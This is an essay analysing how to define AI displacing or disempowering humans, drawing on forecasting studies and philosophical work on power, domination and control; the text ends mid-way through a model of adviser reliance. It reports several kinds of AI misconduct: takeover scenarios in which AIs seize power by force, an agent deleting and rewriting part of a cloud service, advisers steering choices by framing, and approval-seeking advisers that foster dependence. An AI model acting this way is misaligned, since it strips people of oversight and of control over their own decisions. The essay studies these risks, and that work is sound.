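# When Has AI Displaced Humans as the Main Force Shaping the Future? Advisers, Human Enhancement and Chosen Successors

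## The question and three cases that make it hard to answer

In debates about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI), displacement means AI replacing humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. It concerns who or what steers governments, economies and science, not only whether machines take people's jobs, and the term doesn't imply that the result would be good or bad. Forecasters have tried to date displacement, and companies and governments write policies against a related danger that they call loss of control. What they mean by these terms varies a good deal. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what control is, and that writers often fail to distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world in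 the ways people want.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 forecasters for the year, if any, by which they expected to agree with a two-sentence statement about AI. Half of them were worried about AI and half were sceptical of the danger. In the first sentence, AI has displaced humans as the "primary force" deciding what the future holds. In the second, AI is at least as powerful compared with humans as humans were compared with other species in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the exercise and adds in a note that not every participant would regard this as a bad outcome.

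Anyone who agrees with the statement accepts two claims, one about who shapes events and one about relative power, meaning roughly what AI could do to humans that humans could not do back. The two mostly go together between humans and animals, since humans can overpower other mammals and have also remade much of the land those mammals live on. That makes it easy to assume they go together between AI and humans too. One of the worried participants reasoned this way, expecting the aims of a far more capable AI to determine what happens to the planet, much as humans have shaped its surface more than other mammals have.

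For AI, one of the two claims could be true without the other. Suppose every finance ministry in the world set its budget by the recommendations of an AI system that owned nothing, commanded nobody and ran on servers the ministries could switch off in an afternoon. The system would shape more of what happens than any minister does, but it would be odd to compare its power over humans with human power over gorillas. Now suppose a military AI could defeat every army on Earth, but acted only on its government's orders and had so far received hardly any. It would have that kind of power, at least if unused power counts, but humans would still decide what happens.

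FRI's wording gives forecasters no way to record such a split. Someone who expects AI to shape most events by 2040 but to gain overwhelming power only in 2100 must either give the later year or ignore half of the wording. The sceptics in the study did not think ability alone was enough for displacement. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but their median year for displacement was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

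The comparison with other species is also loose. Worried participants were thinking of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. A sceptic brought up cockroaches, which people kill at home but, as far as this participant knew, have never tried to wipe out everywhere. Humans have different amounts of power over rhinoceroses and cockroaches, and a reader could interpret the statement using either.

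### Greenblatt's objection

FRI published its results on 11 March 2024. Josh Rosenberg, Avital Morris and colleagues summarised them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). Two days later, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented under the summary that he was confused about what the statement covered. He asked whether it included humans who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests, humans who slowly enhance themselves until they become artificial intelligences, or humans who carefully select aligned AI successors to control their resources.

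An AI is "aligned" with a person or group if it reliably pursues their aims, so the term is incomplete without specifying whose aims. In Greenblatt's example, they are presumably those of the humans who make the selection. Chin and colleagues summarise *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who regards aligning machine objectives with human values as the central challenge of advanced AI. Greenblatt assumes that people have met this challenge, but the questions are still hard to answer.

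The first case involves AI advisers. In a hypothetical coastal city, the council has to choose between building a higher sea wall and moving three districts inland. Its AI adviser has an accurate picture of what residents care about, models the floods better than any of the city's engineers, and recommends moving. The council agrees, as it did with the last two hundred recommendations. It could refuse but has never found a reason to. If every council, company and household worked this way, AI would be the main force if what counts is the reasoning that produced events, and humans would be if what counts is the aims that reasoning served. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the city and still answer FRI's question differently. Their disagreement wouldn't be about deception, since Greenblatt stipulated that the advisers serve people's interests.

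Merging, the gradual replacement or extension of human minds by artificial parts, is a problem for a different part of the statement, the assumption that there are two parties and one displaces the other. Suppose a woman gets an implant at forty to support her memory. At sixty a larger device takes over the work of damaged brain tissue, and by ninety most of her thinking runs on hardware. Her grandchildren's thinking runs mostly on hardware from the start. There is no particular day when a human became an AI. If her descendants count as humans, displacement never happens in this story, however powerful they become, but if they count as AI, then AI came to run the world at some point without defeating anyone. Some of FRI's sceptics put weight on a future of roughly this kind, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fit their forecasting questions cleanly.

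With chosen successors, the statement looks true on its face. Suppose the last few thousand citizens of a small island nation are old and have no children. They spend decades testing an AI, become satisfied that it understands what they want done with the islands, the savings and the archives, and sign everything over to it. The AI then owns everything and makes the decisions, and the islanders could not take any of it back. But they chose the AI, and it carries out their purposes much as an executor carries out a will. Whether AI has displaced humans here depends partly on who counts as human. In a later comment, Greenblatt counted humanity's chosen successors as human even if they are not biologically human. His examples were emulated minds (human minds running as software) and further modifications of people, so it is less clear that an AI built from scratch, like the islanders', would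 qualify.

### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg, the study's first author, answered the same day. He said FRI had added the question partly because some participants and early readers wanted to explore debates about AI takeover, which some people fear more than mass death or the collapse of civilisation. Takeover means AI systems gaining decisive power that humans did not knowingly and willingly give them. The team had found it difficult to turn this idea into a question whose answer somebody can check. Rosenberg called the resulting question "highly imperfect" and asked for better proposals. He agreed that it allows for good displacement, in which humans choose to defer to AI advisers, and that it is ambiguous if AI merges with humans. He did not say how it applies to chosen successors.

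The concession about advisers is significant because a takeover, by definition, lacks human consent, and neither sentence of FRI's statement mentions consent. A forecaster who answers "2045" may therefore be predicting either an AI takeover or a future in which people willingly rely on very good AI advice, and readers cannot tell which from the date alone. Rosenberg maintained that the gap between the two groups' dates still points to a major difference in how they expect the future to go. That seems fair, since wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of four centuries, but the gap does not show what either group expected.

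Greenblatt and Rosenberg also disagreed about what the question was for. Greenblatt objected that it rests on complicated considerations "mostly unrelated" to what people seem to care about, which is how powerful AI is. In a version of the comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) cross-post on the discussion site LessWrong, he wrote slightly more cautiously that the question seemed to be trying to target AI's power. He suggested asking about AI capabilities and energy use instead. Rosenberg thought those questions useful but replied that they do not directly get at takeover as FRI understood it. In effect, Greenblatt wanted a cleaner measure of relative power, while Rosenberg wanted to ask about a change in who is in charge. The question's text gave some support to both readings, because FRI had put both ideas into the same statement.

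FRI operationalised other hard ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and they count it as existing once more than 60% of a standing panel of US economists agree that it does. The choice of economists is open to dispute, but the procedure lets two forecasters who disagree find out who was right. For displacement, the only test they gave is whether the respondent would later agree that it had happened.

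### Why extinction is easier to define than lost influence

Extinction means that no humans are left, so people can agree on whether it has happened even if they disagree about freedom or good government. FRI could therefore include it in the study's main question, which was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term usually means extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. FRI defined it more narrowly as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Forecasters can't check the million-year condition, but they at least know what outcome to picture.

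Even extinction is hard to define if humans might merge with machines. Rosenberg and colleagues define a human as any biological creature that descends through live births from the humans of 2022, could have viable offspring with them, or would be judged to belong to the genus *Homo* by at least half of a panel of 100 biology professors. If all humans choose to become digital entities, the study counts biological humans as having ceased to exist, but doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe. The study therefore makes an exception for choice when the species disappears, but its statement about displacement doesn't mention choice.

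Influence is much harder to define. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it over some matters but not others, give it away on purpose, or get it back later. Chin and colleagues even cite an author who argues that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Rosenberg told Greenblatt that the FRI team had first wanted to stay closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential even if people survive. After interviewing experts, the team still had no satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for destroyed potential, so they settled for extinction and collapse, which their worried advisers thought would cover enough of the danger.

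Greenblatt thought FRI's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because by default he expected the economy to boom and whoever held power to keep some humans alive. In one of his scenarios, AIs seize the world by force, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still be enough to support an enormous population of digital humans. This would not count as a catastrophe under FRI's criteria, because world output grows and the human population never drops below a million. In another scenario, AIs win legal rights through negotiation, respect ordinary property, and acquire most power and resources through their labour, without a massacre. Greenblatt classed that as an existential catastrophe too, though he granted that people might disagree about how bad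 it would be, since the humans then alive could live full lives in reasonable comfort.

A more recent definition, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), would cover cases of this sort. It separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction for good, even if they stay numerous and prosperous. Depending on AI or delegating to it for a while is not enough. The survivors must also permanently lack any realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, the coastal city is not permanently disempowered as long as its council could really dismiss the adviser. The islanders are, although they arranged it themselves and got what they wanted. The woman with the implants is as hard to classify as before.

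This is clearer than FRI's statement about what people would have to lose, but it depends heavily on the words "meaningful" and "realistic". It is also harder to apply than a test for extinction, which only requires showing that no one is left, because judging disempowerment requires showing that the survivors will never regain power.

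## What humans would lose: power, influence or control

The claim that humans would lose out to AI could mean several things. Humans might lose control without anyone else gaining it, as a pilot does when the rudder jams. They might have little say and still get everything they want, like an elderly man whose daughter runs his household well. Or they might end up much worse off. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sorts the possible losses by the kind of power people would lose. Chin and colleagues look instead at whether people can still set goals and reach them.

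### Power over people and power to do things

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, starts from an old distinction between power over people and power to do things. One person has power over another to the extent that she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. For example, a landlord has power over tenants if she can make them leave by threatening to raise the rent. A person has power to do things to the extent that a broad range of actions is open to her. A farmer with land, tools and seed has the power to feed a family, even if she can't give anyone orders.

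Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach uses this power to improve their skills and further their careers. This coach does not disempower the team, but one whose power was illegitimate would. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could ignore or act against the interests of the people under it. By that standard, good intentions are not enough to make the coach's power legitimate, though it helps that the players can leave.

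He then defines three forms of human disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the power to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something meaningful to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing whatever influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation, with AI systems playing the key role instead.

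People could suffer one of these losses without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The humans may live well and govern themselves, but they have no say in most of what happens, and Bales describes them as largely disenfranchised. He accepts that some people would not call this disempowerment, and thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from a judgement about whether the outcome is bad. He also allows that human disenfranchisement might be just in a civilisation shared by humans and AIs, if the AIs had moral status and outnumbered the humans, though it would not follow that humans should set out to create such a civilisation.

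Disenfranchisement is the closest of his terms to displacement, but humans could lose much of their influence before AI became the main force shaping the future.

### Why a gain for AI is not automatically a loss for humans

Bales thinks a simple argument that AI will disempower people uses "power" in a different sense in each of its two premises. The first premise is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. The second is that AI systems will gain power. The conclusion is that somebody will lose power, probably including humans.

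The premise that AI will gain power usually rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire things like money, energy and computing equipment, because they are useful for most purposes. This kind of power is the ability to do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, while the patients who recover can also do more than before. The other premise, that humans lose power when AI gains it, is true of domination, since dominating requires someone to dominate. Because the two premises use "power" in different senses, they don't support the conclusion that humans will lose power.

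Bales sometimes applies the premise about winners and losers to all power over people. His example of a basketball coach shows that this is too broad, because the coach gains power over the players without disempowering them. The premise holds only for illegitimate power. So an argument that uses it to conclude that AI systems would disempower humans has to show that their power over humans would be illegitimate, not just that they would gain it.

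Humans could still lose out, but the argument for expecting it needs more assumptions. AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. They would have to be strong enough to overpower humans, but not so strong that human labour was useless to them and human resistance no longer threatened them. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure that it exists. The argument is also strongest if an AI would gain more from force than from trade, which is far from certain because humans would probably retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still controlled.

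AI systems could also harm people without giving them orders, by taking the resources people depend on. A system with modest goals would need few resources, but one whose goals covered vast distances and long periods might try to acquire nearly all of them. People could then lose their livelihoods and their influence over civilisation.

Bales assumes throughout this reasoning that the AI systems have no concern for human flourishing. That suits a paper on takeover, but it means his arguments about what is likely don't apply to Greenblatt's loyal advisers and chosen successors. His definitions still apply, because it makes sense to ask whether a loyal adviser dominates, incapacitates or disenfranchises the people it advises.

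The definitions also help in examining bolder claims. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung (2024) argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example. One of his premises is that disempowering humanity would help achieve a large range of misaligned goals, so AI systems with such goals will try to do it. This premise is more plausible for some losses than for others. Bales points out that an AI that wanted to remove humans as a threat might only have to keep a few dangerous technologies away from them, as governments already do with private citizens. People would lose power but could survive and keep much of their influence over the future. Bales considers the case for more radical disempowerment speculative.

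### Shaped desires and plans left behind

Bales discusses two awkward cases in footnotes, and both matter for displacement. In one, AI systems shape what people believe and want, and so influence civilisation indirectly. Suppose an AI persuades most of a country's voters to want nuclear power stations, and they vote for a party that builds them. Bales says this sort of influence isn't disenfranchisement, although it raises similar issues. By his definition he is right, because humans made the decision. But if AI had produced most of an electorate's desires, there would be a good case that it had displaced the voters.

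There is some evidence that algorithms can change political views. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed moved users' attitudes towards more conservative positions, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This is a long way from producing an electorate's desires, and a company run by humans built the feed.

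In the other footnote, Bales says he expects that humans would have no influence after going extinct, but that if AI systems then carried out a plan humans had made, humanity would "in a sense" be directing civilisation. By the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the islanders who signed everything over to an AI are permanently disempowered, but on Bales's view they might go on directing the islands after the last of them has died.

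How much the islanders would direct depends on how much the plan settles. An instruction to keep the harbour open is clear enough for a few decades, but it gives little guidance once the sea has covered the harbour, and the AI will then have to decide what to do. The more its decisions concern things the islanders never thought about, the harder it is to describe the islands' future as their doing.

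### Power that nobody uses

The obedient military AI, which could defeat any army, raised the question of whether unused power counts. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that it does. He is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, which holds that you are free only if nobody can interfere with you at will. In his example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider holds the reins.

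In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A master therefore dominates his slaves even if he is kind and never gives them an order. A government that taxes its citizens need not dominate them if they can effectively contest the tax, even if they dislike paying it.

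Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies this to what many people would consider the best possible outcome, a superintelligent AI that wishes humanity well. Sparrow argues that even if such an AI interfered only when it was in people's interests, it would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. He thinks it would help somewhat if the AI asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, but that this would not be enough. In a free society, those in power have to justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so people would have no such check.

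Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it did want to. In his view, freedom requires that the AI be unable to act against human interests, and he doubts that designers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He adds that if they fixed its motives permanently, any mistake in its idea of human interests might become permanent too.

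If Pettit and Sparrow are right, people lose their freedom when an AI becomes able to overrule them, which could be many years before it overrules anyone. The military AI dominates humanity if its government could not stop it, even if it has always obeyed. But the AI that sets the finance ministries' budgets doesn't dominate anyone, as long as the ministries really can switch it off and manage without it. AI could therefore dominate humans without displacing them, and could perhaps displace them without dominating anyone.

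Bales agrees that capable AI systems in charge of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans in this sense, even without using their power. He considers this fairly clear and concentrates on power that AI actively exercises. He mentions a possible exception, in which AI systems set up institutions that limit their own power over humans. This probably wouldn't satisfy Pettit, who in later work describes the problem as interference "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". If AI judges reliably restrained AI soldiers, people would be safer but would depend on the judges.

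In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow by putting God in the place of the AI. Luck argues that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would also dominate people, since they could neither control nor overthrow God. Anyone who would still like God to exist must therefore deny that people should want complete freedom from domination. Luck then asks readers to compare two futures in which luxury has corrupted humanity and people decide to attack alien civilisations before those can become a threat. He prefers the future in which the AI can act against human interests and prevents the attack to the one in which it cannot and the attack goes ahead. He adds that parents also have arbitrary power over their children, and that taking it away would do more harm than good. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop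 them for the right reasons.

Luck accepts Sparrow's main claim, that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and denies only that this must be bad. Luck's argument is weaker as a case for building one, because it depends on the AI being the right kind of agent, and Luck is not particularly confident that it would be. The comparison with parents is also limited, as Luck recognises, because adults aren't vulnerable in the way that children are. Parents' power also fades as children grow up, while Luck's argument doesn't require the AI's power to end.

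The republican worry doesn't depend on superintelligence. Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) uses digital advertising and social media algorithms to argue that AI already threatens freedom from unaccountable power. But people own and run these algorithms, so the unaccountable power may be theirs rather than the AI's.

### Control as setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues are concerned more with whether people can get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, than with controlling AI systems. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise under this definition, because the sun would rise anyway, and a lottery winner isn't in control because she could not reliably win again.

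In their terms, an entity sets goals and uses a system to reach them. The entity can be a person, a company, a country or even an AI, if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed. To be in control, the entity needs four things.

1. It must be able to set goals and change them. When a road closes, a delivery company has to be able to choose another route or decide to deliver late.
2. Its system needs a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
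3. The system needs "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby for having enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment does. A heater that copes with frost but not with a blizzard lacks it. So does a more powerful heater whose settings never let it run at full power.
4. The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. If the company pays drivers a bonus for every parcel they scan at the customer's address, a driver can scan the parcels and keep them.

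The last two requirements often conflict. A driver who is free to improvise can handle more problems, but also has more opportunities to do something the company doesn't want. Anyone who delegates work to a capable AI faces the same trade-off.

Chin and colleagues also express control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*) of a goal *g* and a system *s*. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, even if the system ultimately fails. An entity controls a goal if it has some system available for which the value is "yes". Someone can therefore control a goal without controlling all of its sub-goals. A delivery company, for example, can control whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver steers.

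For the same reason, humans might keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling AI. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock without commanding each sheep. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI systems, unlike sheep, might outwit the people managing them. Chin and colleagues accept that in an extreme case AI systems could create more disruption than any human system could handle.

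Humans can also lose control without AI gaining it. AI-generated fake evidence may overwhelm courts, although no AI is trying to run them. Chin and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers lost control of services that depended on it, and nobody else gained control of them. Many organisations could fail at once in this way, because in 2025 three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces.

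Whether someone has lost control depends on the person and the goals in question. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost control of the ship and of his own life. Some surviving passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but still achieved their more important goals of staying alive and reaching America.

Chin and colleagues regard the losses that Bales describes as similar to what they call loss of control, but humans could be disenfranchised and still be in control. This is because Bales's definition depends on how much of civilisation humans influence, whereas control depends on what they are trying to do. The humans who keep the Earth while AI takes the galaxy are largely disenfranchised, yet they may be in control if all their goals concern the Earth and they reliably achieve them. One could object that they have lost the ability to set goals for the rest of the galaxy, which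 Chin and colleagues could count as a partial loss of control, but people who never wanted to leave the Earth would hardly notice this loss.

### A city planned by AI

Suppose a city of 400,000 people hands its planning to an AI. Every four years the elected council sets three aims: typical rents should take no more than a third of income, nobody should live on land that is likely to flood, and everyone should have a park within ten minutes' walk. The AI does the rest. It collects the data, draws the map, grants building permits and hires contractors. Residents can appeal to a panel of three human planners, and the council can end the arrangement.

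At first, Bales would have little reason to call the residents disempowered. They can afford their homes and live good lives, so the AI hasn't incapacitated them. It does have power over them, because it can make a family leave a house by the river. But this looks like the coach's power as long as appeals work and the council really could dismiss the AI.

Ten years later the human planners have retired, nobody has trained new ones, and the appeals panel approves plans it can't check. Rents are still low. The council can no longer dismiss the AI without halting construction for years. For Sparrow, this would be enough to make the residents unfree, even though the AI treats them exactly as it did before, because they are under a power they cannot effectively resist.

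Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. The term concerns the whole of civilisation, but the same question applies to a city. The council chose the three aims, but thousands of different maps would satisfy them. By choosing among these maps, the AI decides which districts grow and whether the city becomes dense or spreads into the countryside. Bales measures disenfranchisement by how much influence humans lack, but he gives no method for comparing the council's influence over the aims with the AI's influence over the map. If the council had set three hundred aims, it would have done much more to shape the city.

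Chin and colleagues would treat the AI as part of the system through which the council pursues its goals, so the test would be whether that system meets the four requirements, even if the council does no planning itself. If the council votes to save an old market and the AI redraws the map within a week, the council can still change its goals. It may be unable to do so if the AI has already signed a thirty-year contract for the site, even though the AI has disobeyed nobody. If the council learns about rents only from the AI, it cannot tell when the figures are wrong. A cyberattack could leave the city with nobody who knows how to run the drains. The AI might also keep rents down by approving thousands of one-room flats, when the council's larger purpose was to stop families from leaving.

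The answer also depends on whose control is in question. Tenants in a district that the AI has marked for demolition may have wanted only to stay where they were. They have lost control over whether they stay, even if the council achieves everything it wanted.

The two approaches give more similar verdicts when planning the city is itself one of the council's goals. After ten years the council can't achieve that goal, so it has lost control of it. But if nobody on the council wants human planners back, the council has no such goal to lose control of, while Sparrow would still say the residents are unfree. This is a reason not to judge the arrangement only by whether people get what they currently want.

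Both accounts have trouble with an AI that changes what people want. Suppose the AI illustrates every proposal for a tower with attractive pictures, and after twenty years most residents want to live among towers. For Bales, this isn't disenfranchisement. Chin and colleagues would call it a loss of control if the new wish worked against the residents' higher goals, the highest of which they call ideals. But the AI could have changed the ideals too, so that the wish no longer conflicted with them. Chin and colleagues mention what people "would endorse on reflection", which could be used to criticise the new ideals, but they don't include it in their definition of control.

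### Which humans count

Now suppose the mayor and two property developers take over the planning AI and abolish elections. They decide what the city should look like, and the AI carries out their wishes. Humans still determine what happens in the city, although a tenant who loses her home has no more say than if the AI had acted alone.

Under Bales's definition, humanity isn't disenfranchised if civilisation follows the whims of a single human dictator, because it is still under human influence. He recognises that a group of people could use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else, but treats this as a separate problem from AI takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute's statement about displacement could also exclude such cases, because it refers to "humans" without specifying how many. A forecaster who expects one man with an army of obedient robots to rule the world could answer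 that AI will never displace humans.

In the mayor's city, three people used AI to displace everybody else. Humans are still in charge there, but most of them have lost their say. Reporting both facts is more informative than counting humans as in charge only if most people have some influence. That definition would misidentify who took power in the city. It also wouldn't work for an absolute monarchy, where most people had almost no influence, because AI can't displace them from a position they never held.

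The choice matters again if the AI later removes the mayor and the developers. Humans have then lost their influence over the city, but little has changed for nearly all of them, and their lives may even improve. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is different from the loss of democratic control. His definition refers to the influence that humanity "would otherwise have", so the size of the loss depends on what would have happened without the AI. The residents have lost a great deal if they would soon have overthrown the mayor and restored elections, but very little if the mayor's rule would have lasted for centuries.

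Chin and colleagues always ask whose control is at stake, rather than giving a single verdict. In a democracy, voters keep the government's goals close to their own by threatening to remove it. A government can gain control at citizens' expense by using AI to restrict what they can do. This account fits the mayor's city well, but it doesn't show whether humanity as a whole is in control. Chin and colleagues treat humanity as an entity with no central authority, whose goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people. They cite the recovery of the ozone layer as an example of humanity's control loop working, since people detected the damage, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban. Humanity's goal is much harder to identify when the mayor wants to demolish a district and its tenants want to stay.

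Different generations can disagree in the same way. Suppose one generation writes a plan for civilisation and builds AI systems to follow it whatever later generations want. Bales's footnote about plans concerned a world with no humans left, where it seems reasonable to give the planners some credit for what happens. But if the planners' great-grandchildren are alive and want something else, humans still direct civilisation in a sense, but only through a plan made by people who have died.

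## When people follow AI advisers they trust

Loyal advisers are the closest of the cases Greenblatt raised to something people already have. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that after talking to an AI for 20 minutes, people reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships. That is far from displacement, but a person can go from asking an occasional question to letting AI settle almost everything without giving up the right to refuse. It isn't obvious when the AI's judgement has replaced their own.

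### From asking to following

A fruit grower, for example, must decide on spring evenings whether to light heaters among her apricot trees to protect them from frost. In her first season with an AI adviser, she asks it only for facts, such as the humidity and the likely wind, and uses them to judge for herself whether frost is coming.

The next year she also asks the adviser whether there will be frost, and compares its answer with her own. When they disagree, she walks down to the lowest row with a thermometer. She may now end up acting on either her own judgement or the adviser's. She loses some sleep by checking, but she also learns how good the adviser is.

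By the fourth year she follows the recommendation without checking it, and either lights the heaters or goes to bed. She could still refuse, but she no longer forms her own opinion about what to do, so she has no reason to.

This can be sensible. Suppose the grower is right on 70% of nights and the adviser on 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of nights. Only the adviser is right on 27%, and only the grower is right on 7%, so the adviser is right in about 79% of their disagreements. A grower who wants to be right will never override it unless she can tell when she is the one who is right.

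She can still override the adviser, and nobody has deceived her, but her own judgement on these questions changes nothing. The heaters burn on the same nights they would if she had no opinion. She still has what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but the adviser now has real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

Overriding the adviser makes sense again if she knows when she is more accurate. Suppose that on one night in five the wind comes off the lake, and on those nights she is right 95% of the time and the adviser 90%. She should then follow her own judgment, because she will be right in about 68% of their disagreements. This raises her overall accuracy from 90% to 91%, and she overrules the adviser on fewer than three nights in a hundred. If the adviser improves to 96% on lake-wind nights, she no longer has a reason to overrule it on any night.

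An opinion that never changes a decision can still warn people that their adviser has become less accurate. If the adviser's accuracy drops to 60% and the grower still makes her own guess every evening, she will disagree with it on 46% of nights instead of 34%. She would notice the drop anyway, because she can check the blossom for frost damage in the morning. The coastal council that moved three districts inland may wait fifty years to learn whether it was right, and until then a rise in disagreement with its adviser could be its only warning.

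People can stop checking an AI's advice without first working out how likely it is to be right. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own judgement. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in these experiments accurate advice improved people's answers, faulty advice left them less accurate than people without AI, and consulting the AI raised their confidence even when it led them to wrong answers.

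PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the third experiment, in which half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether they had answered correctly. These participants rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. This difference is better evidence of surrender than the fact that people accepted bad advice, because it means they could have caught errors they otherwise let through. Accepting bad advice is not by itself a sign of surrender, since the grower is right to accept all her adviser's mistakes.

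*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know the answer, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. But the researchers had designed the questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether an adviser that is usually right has the same effect.

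### Letting the adviser frame the options

So far the grower has asked the questions. Suppose she now lets the adviser run the heaters and, each January, draw up three plans for the orchard, and she picks one. A bad adviser could already give her a wrong answer, but now it can also decide a matter by leaving out an option. If no plan mentions replacing the apricots with late-flowering apples, which would make most frosts harmless, she won't see that there was a decision to object to.

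The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of power in 1962, as Oberman (2026) notes in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. It works by excluding options from consideration before anybody contests a choice.

Framing can decide the outcome even when nobody hides anything. Suppose the grower dies and her three children must sell the orchard, lease it or farm it. Anna prefers selling, then leasing, then farming. Ben prefers leasing, then farming, then selling. Carla prefers farming, then selling, then leasing. They ask the adviser to chair the discussion. It holds a vote between two options, then a vote between the winner and the third. If it starts with selling against leasing, selling wins but then loses to farming, so they farm. If it starts with leasing against farming, they end up selling. If it starts with farming against selling, they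 end up leasing. The children vote honestly and the adviser says nothing false, but the order of the votes determines what happens to the orchard.

Human chairs and civil servants have this power too. But when an uncle chairs a family's meetings, his relatives can usually guess what he wants, and he chairs meetings for only that family.

### Whether influence survives through the choice of goals

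A grower who defers to her adviser about frost can still choose what she wants the heaters to achieve. She might want the largest crop, the smallest fuel bill, or clean air for her neighbours. A loyal adviser would recommend different things in each case, so her wishes would still affect what happens even though her judgement about the weather no longer counted. This is probably the best reason to deny that loyal advisers displace anyone, and it suggests a rough test. Growers' aims have some influence if two growers with the same land but different aims end up with different orchards, but not if every grower in the valley gets the same plan whatever she asks for.

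As with the AI-planned city, people who set only a few broad aims leave most of the details to the adviser. A deeper problem is that people also ask for advice about the aims themselves. The grower may ask whether she should give up the orchard to live nearer her grandchildren. She had good reason to defer to the adviser about frost because it had been right more often than she had. It has no comparable record on how much the orchard should matter to her compared with her grandchildren, so that reason doesn't apply here.

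People seem to exercise some judgement over such advice. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. But suppose the adviser gives good justifications and gradually becomes the source of most of the grower's aims. She would still pass the rough test, because a change in her aims would change the orchard, even though both changes would come from the adviser.

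### An adviser that can only talk

An adviser that seeks a person's approval might make her more dependent than is good for her, while one that cares only about her interests has no reason to. Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, built a model of when an approval-seeking adviser would do this. He starts from an old proposal for making AI safe by letting it only answer questions. He points out that people can ignore such a system in any single exchange, which makes it seem harmless, but may ignore it less and less over a long relationship.

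In the model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε of rounds and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The adviser's own messages change this fraction from one round to the next:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it. Because of the factor (1 − ε), a message builds less reliance in someone who already follows most of the advice.

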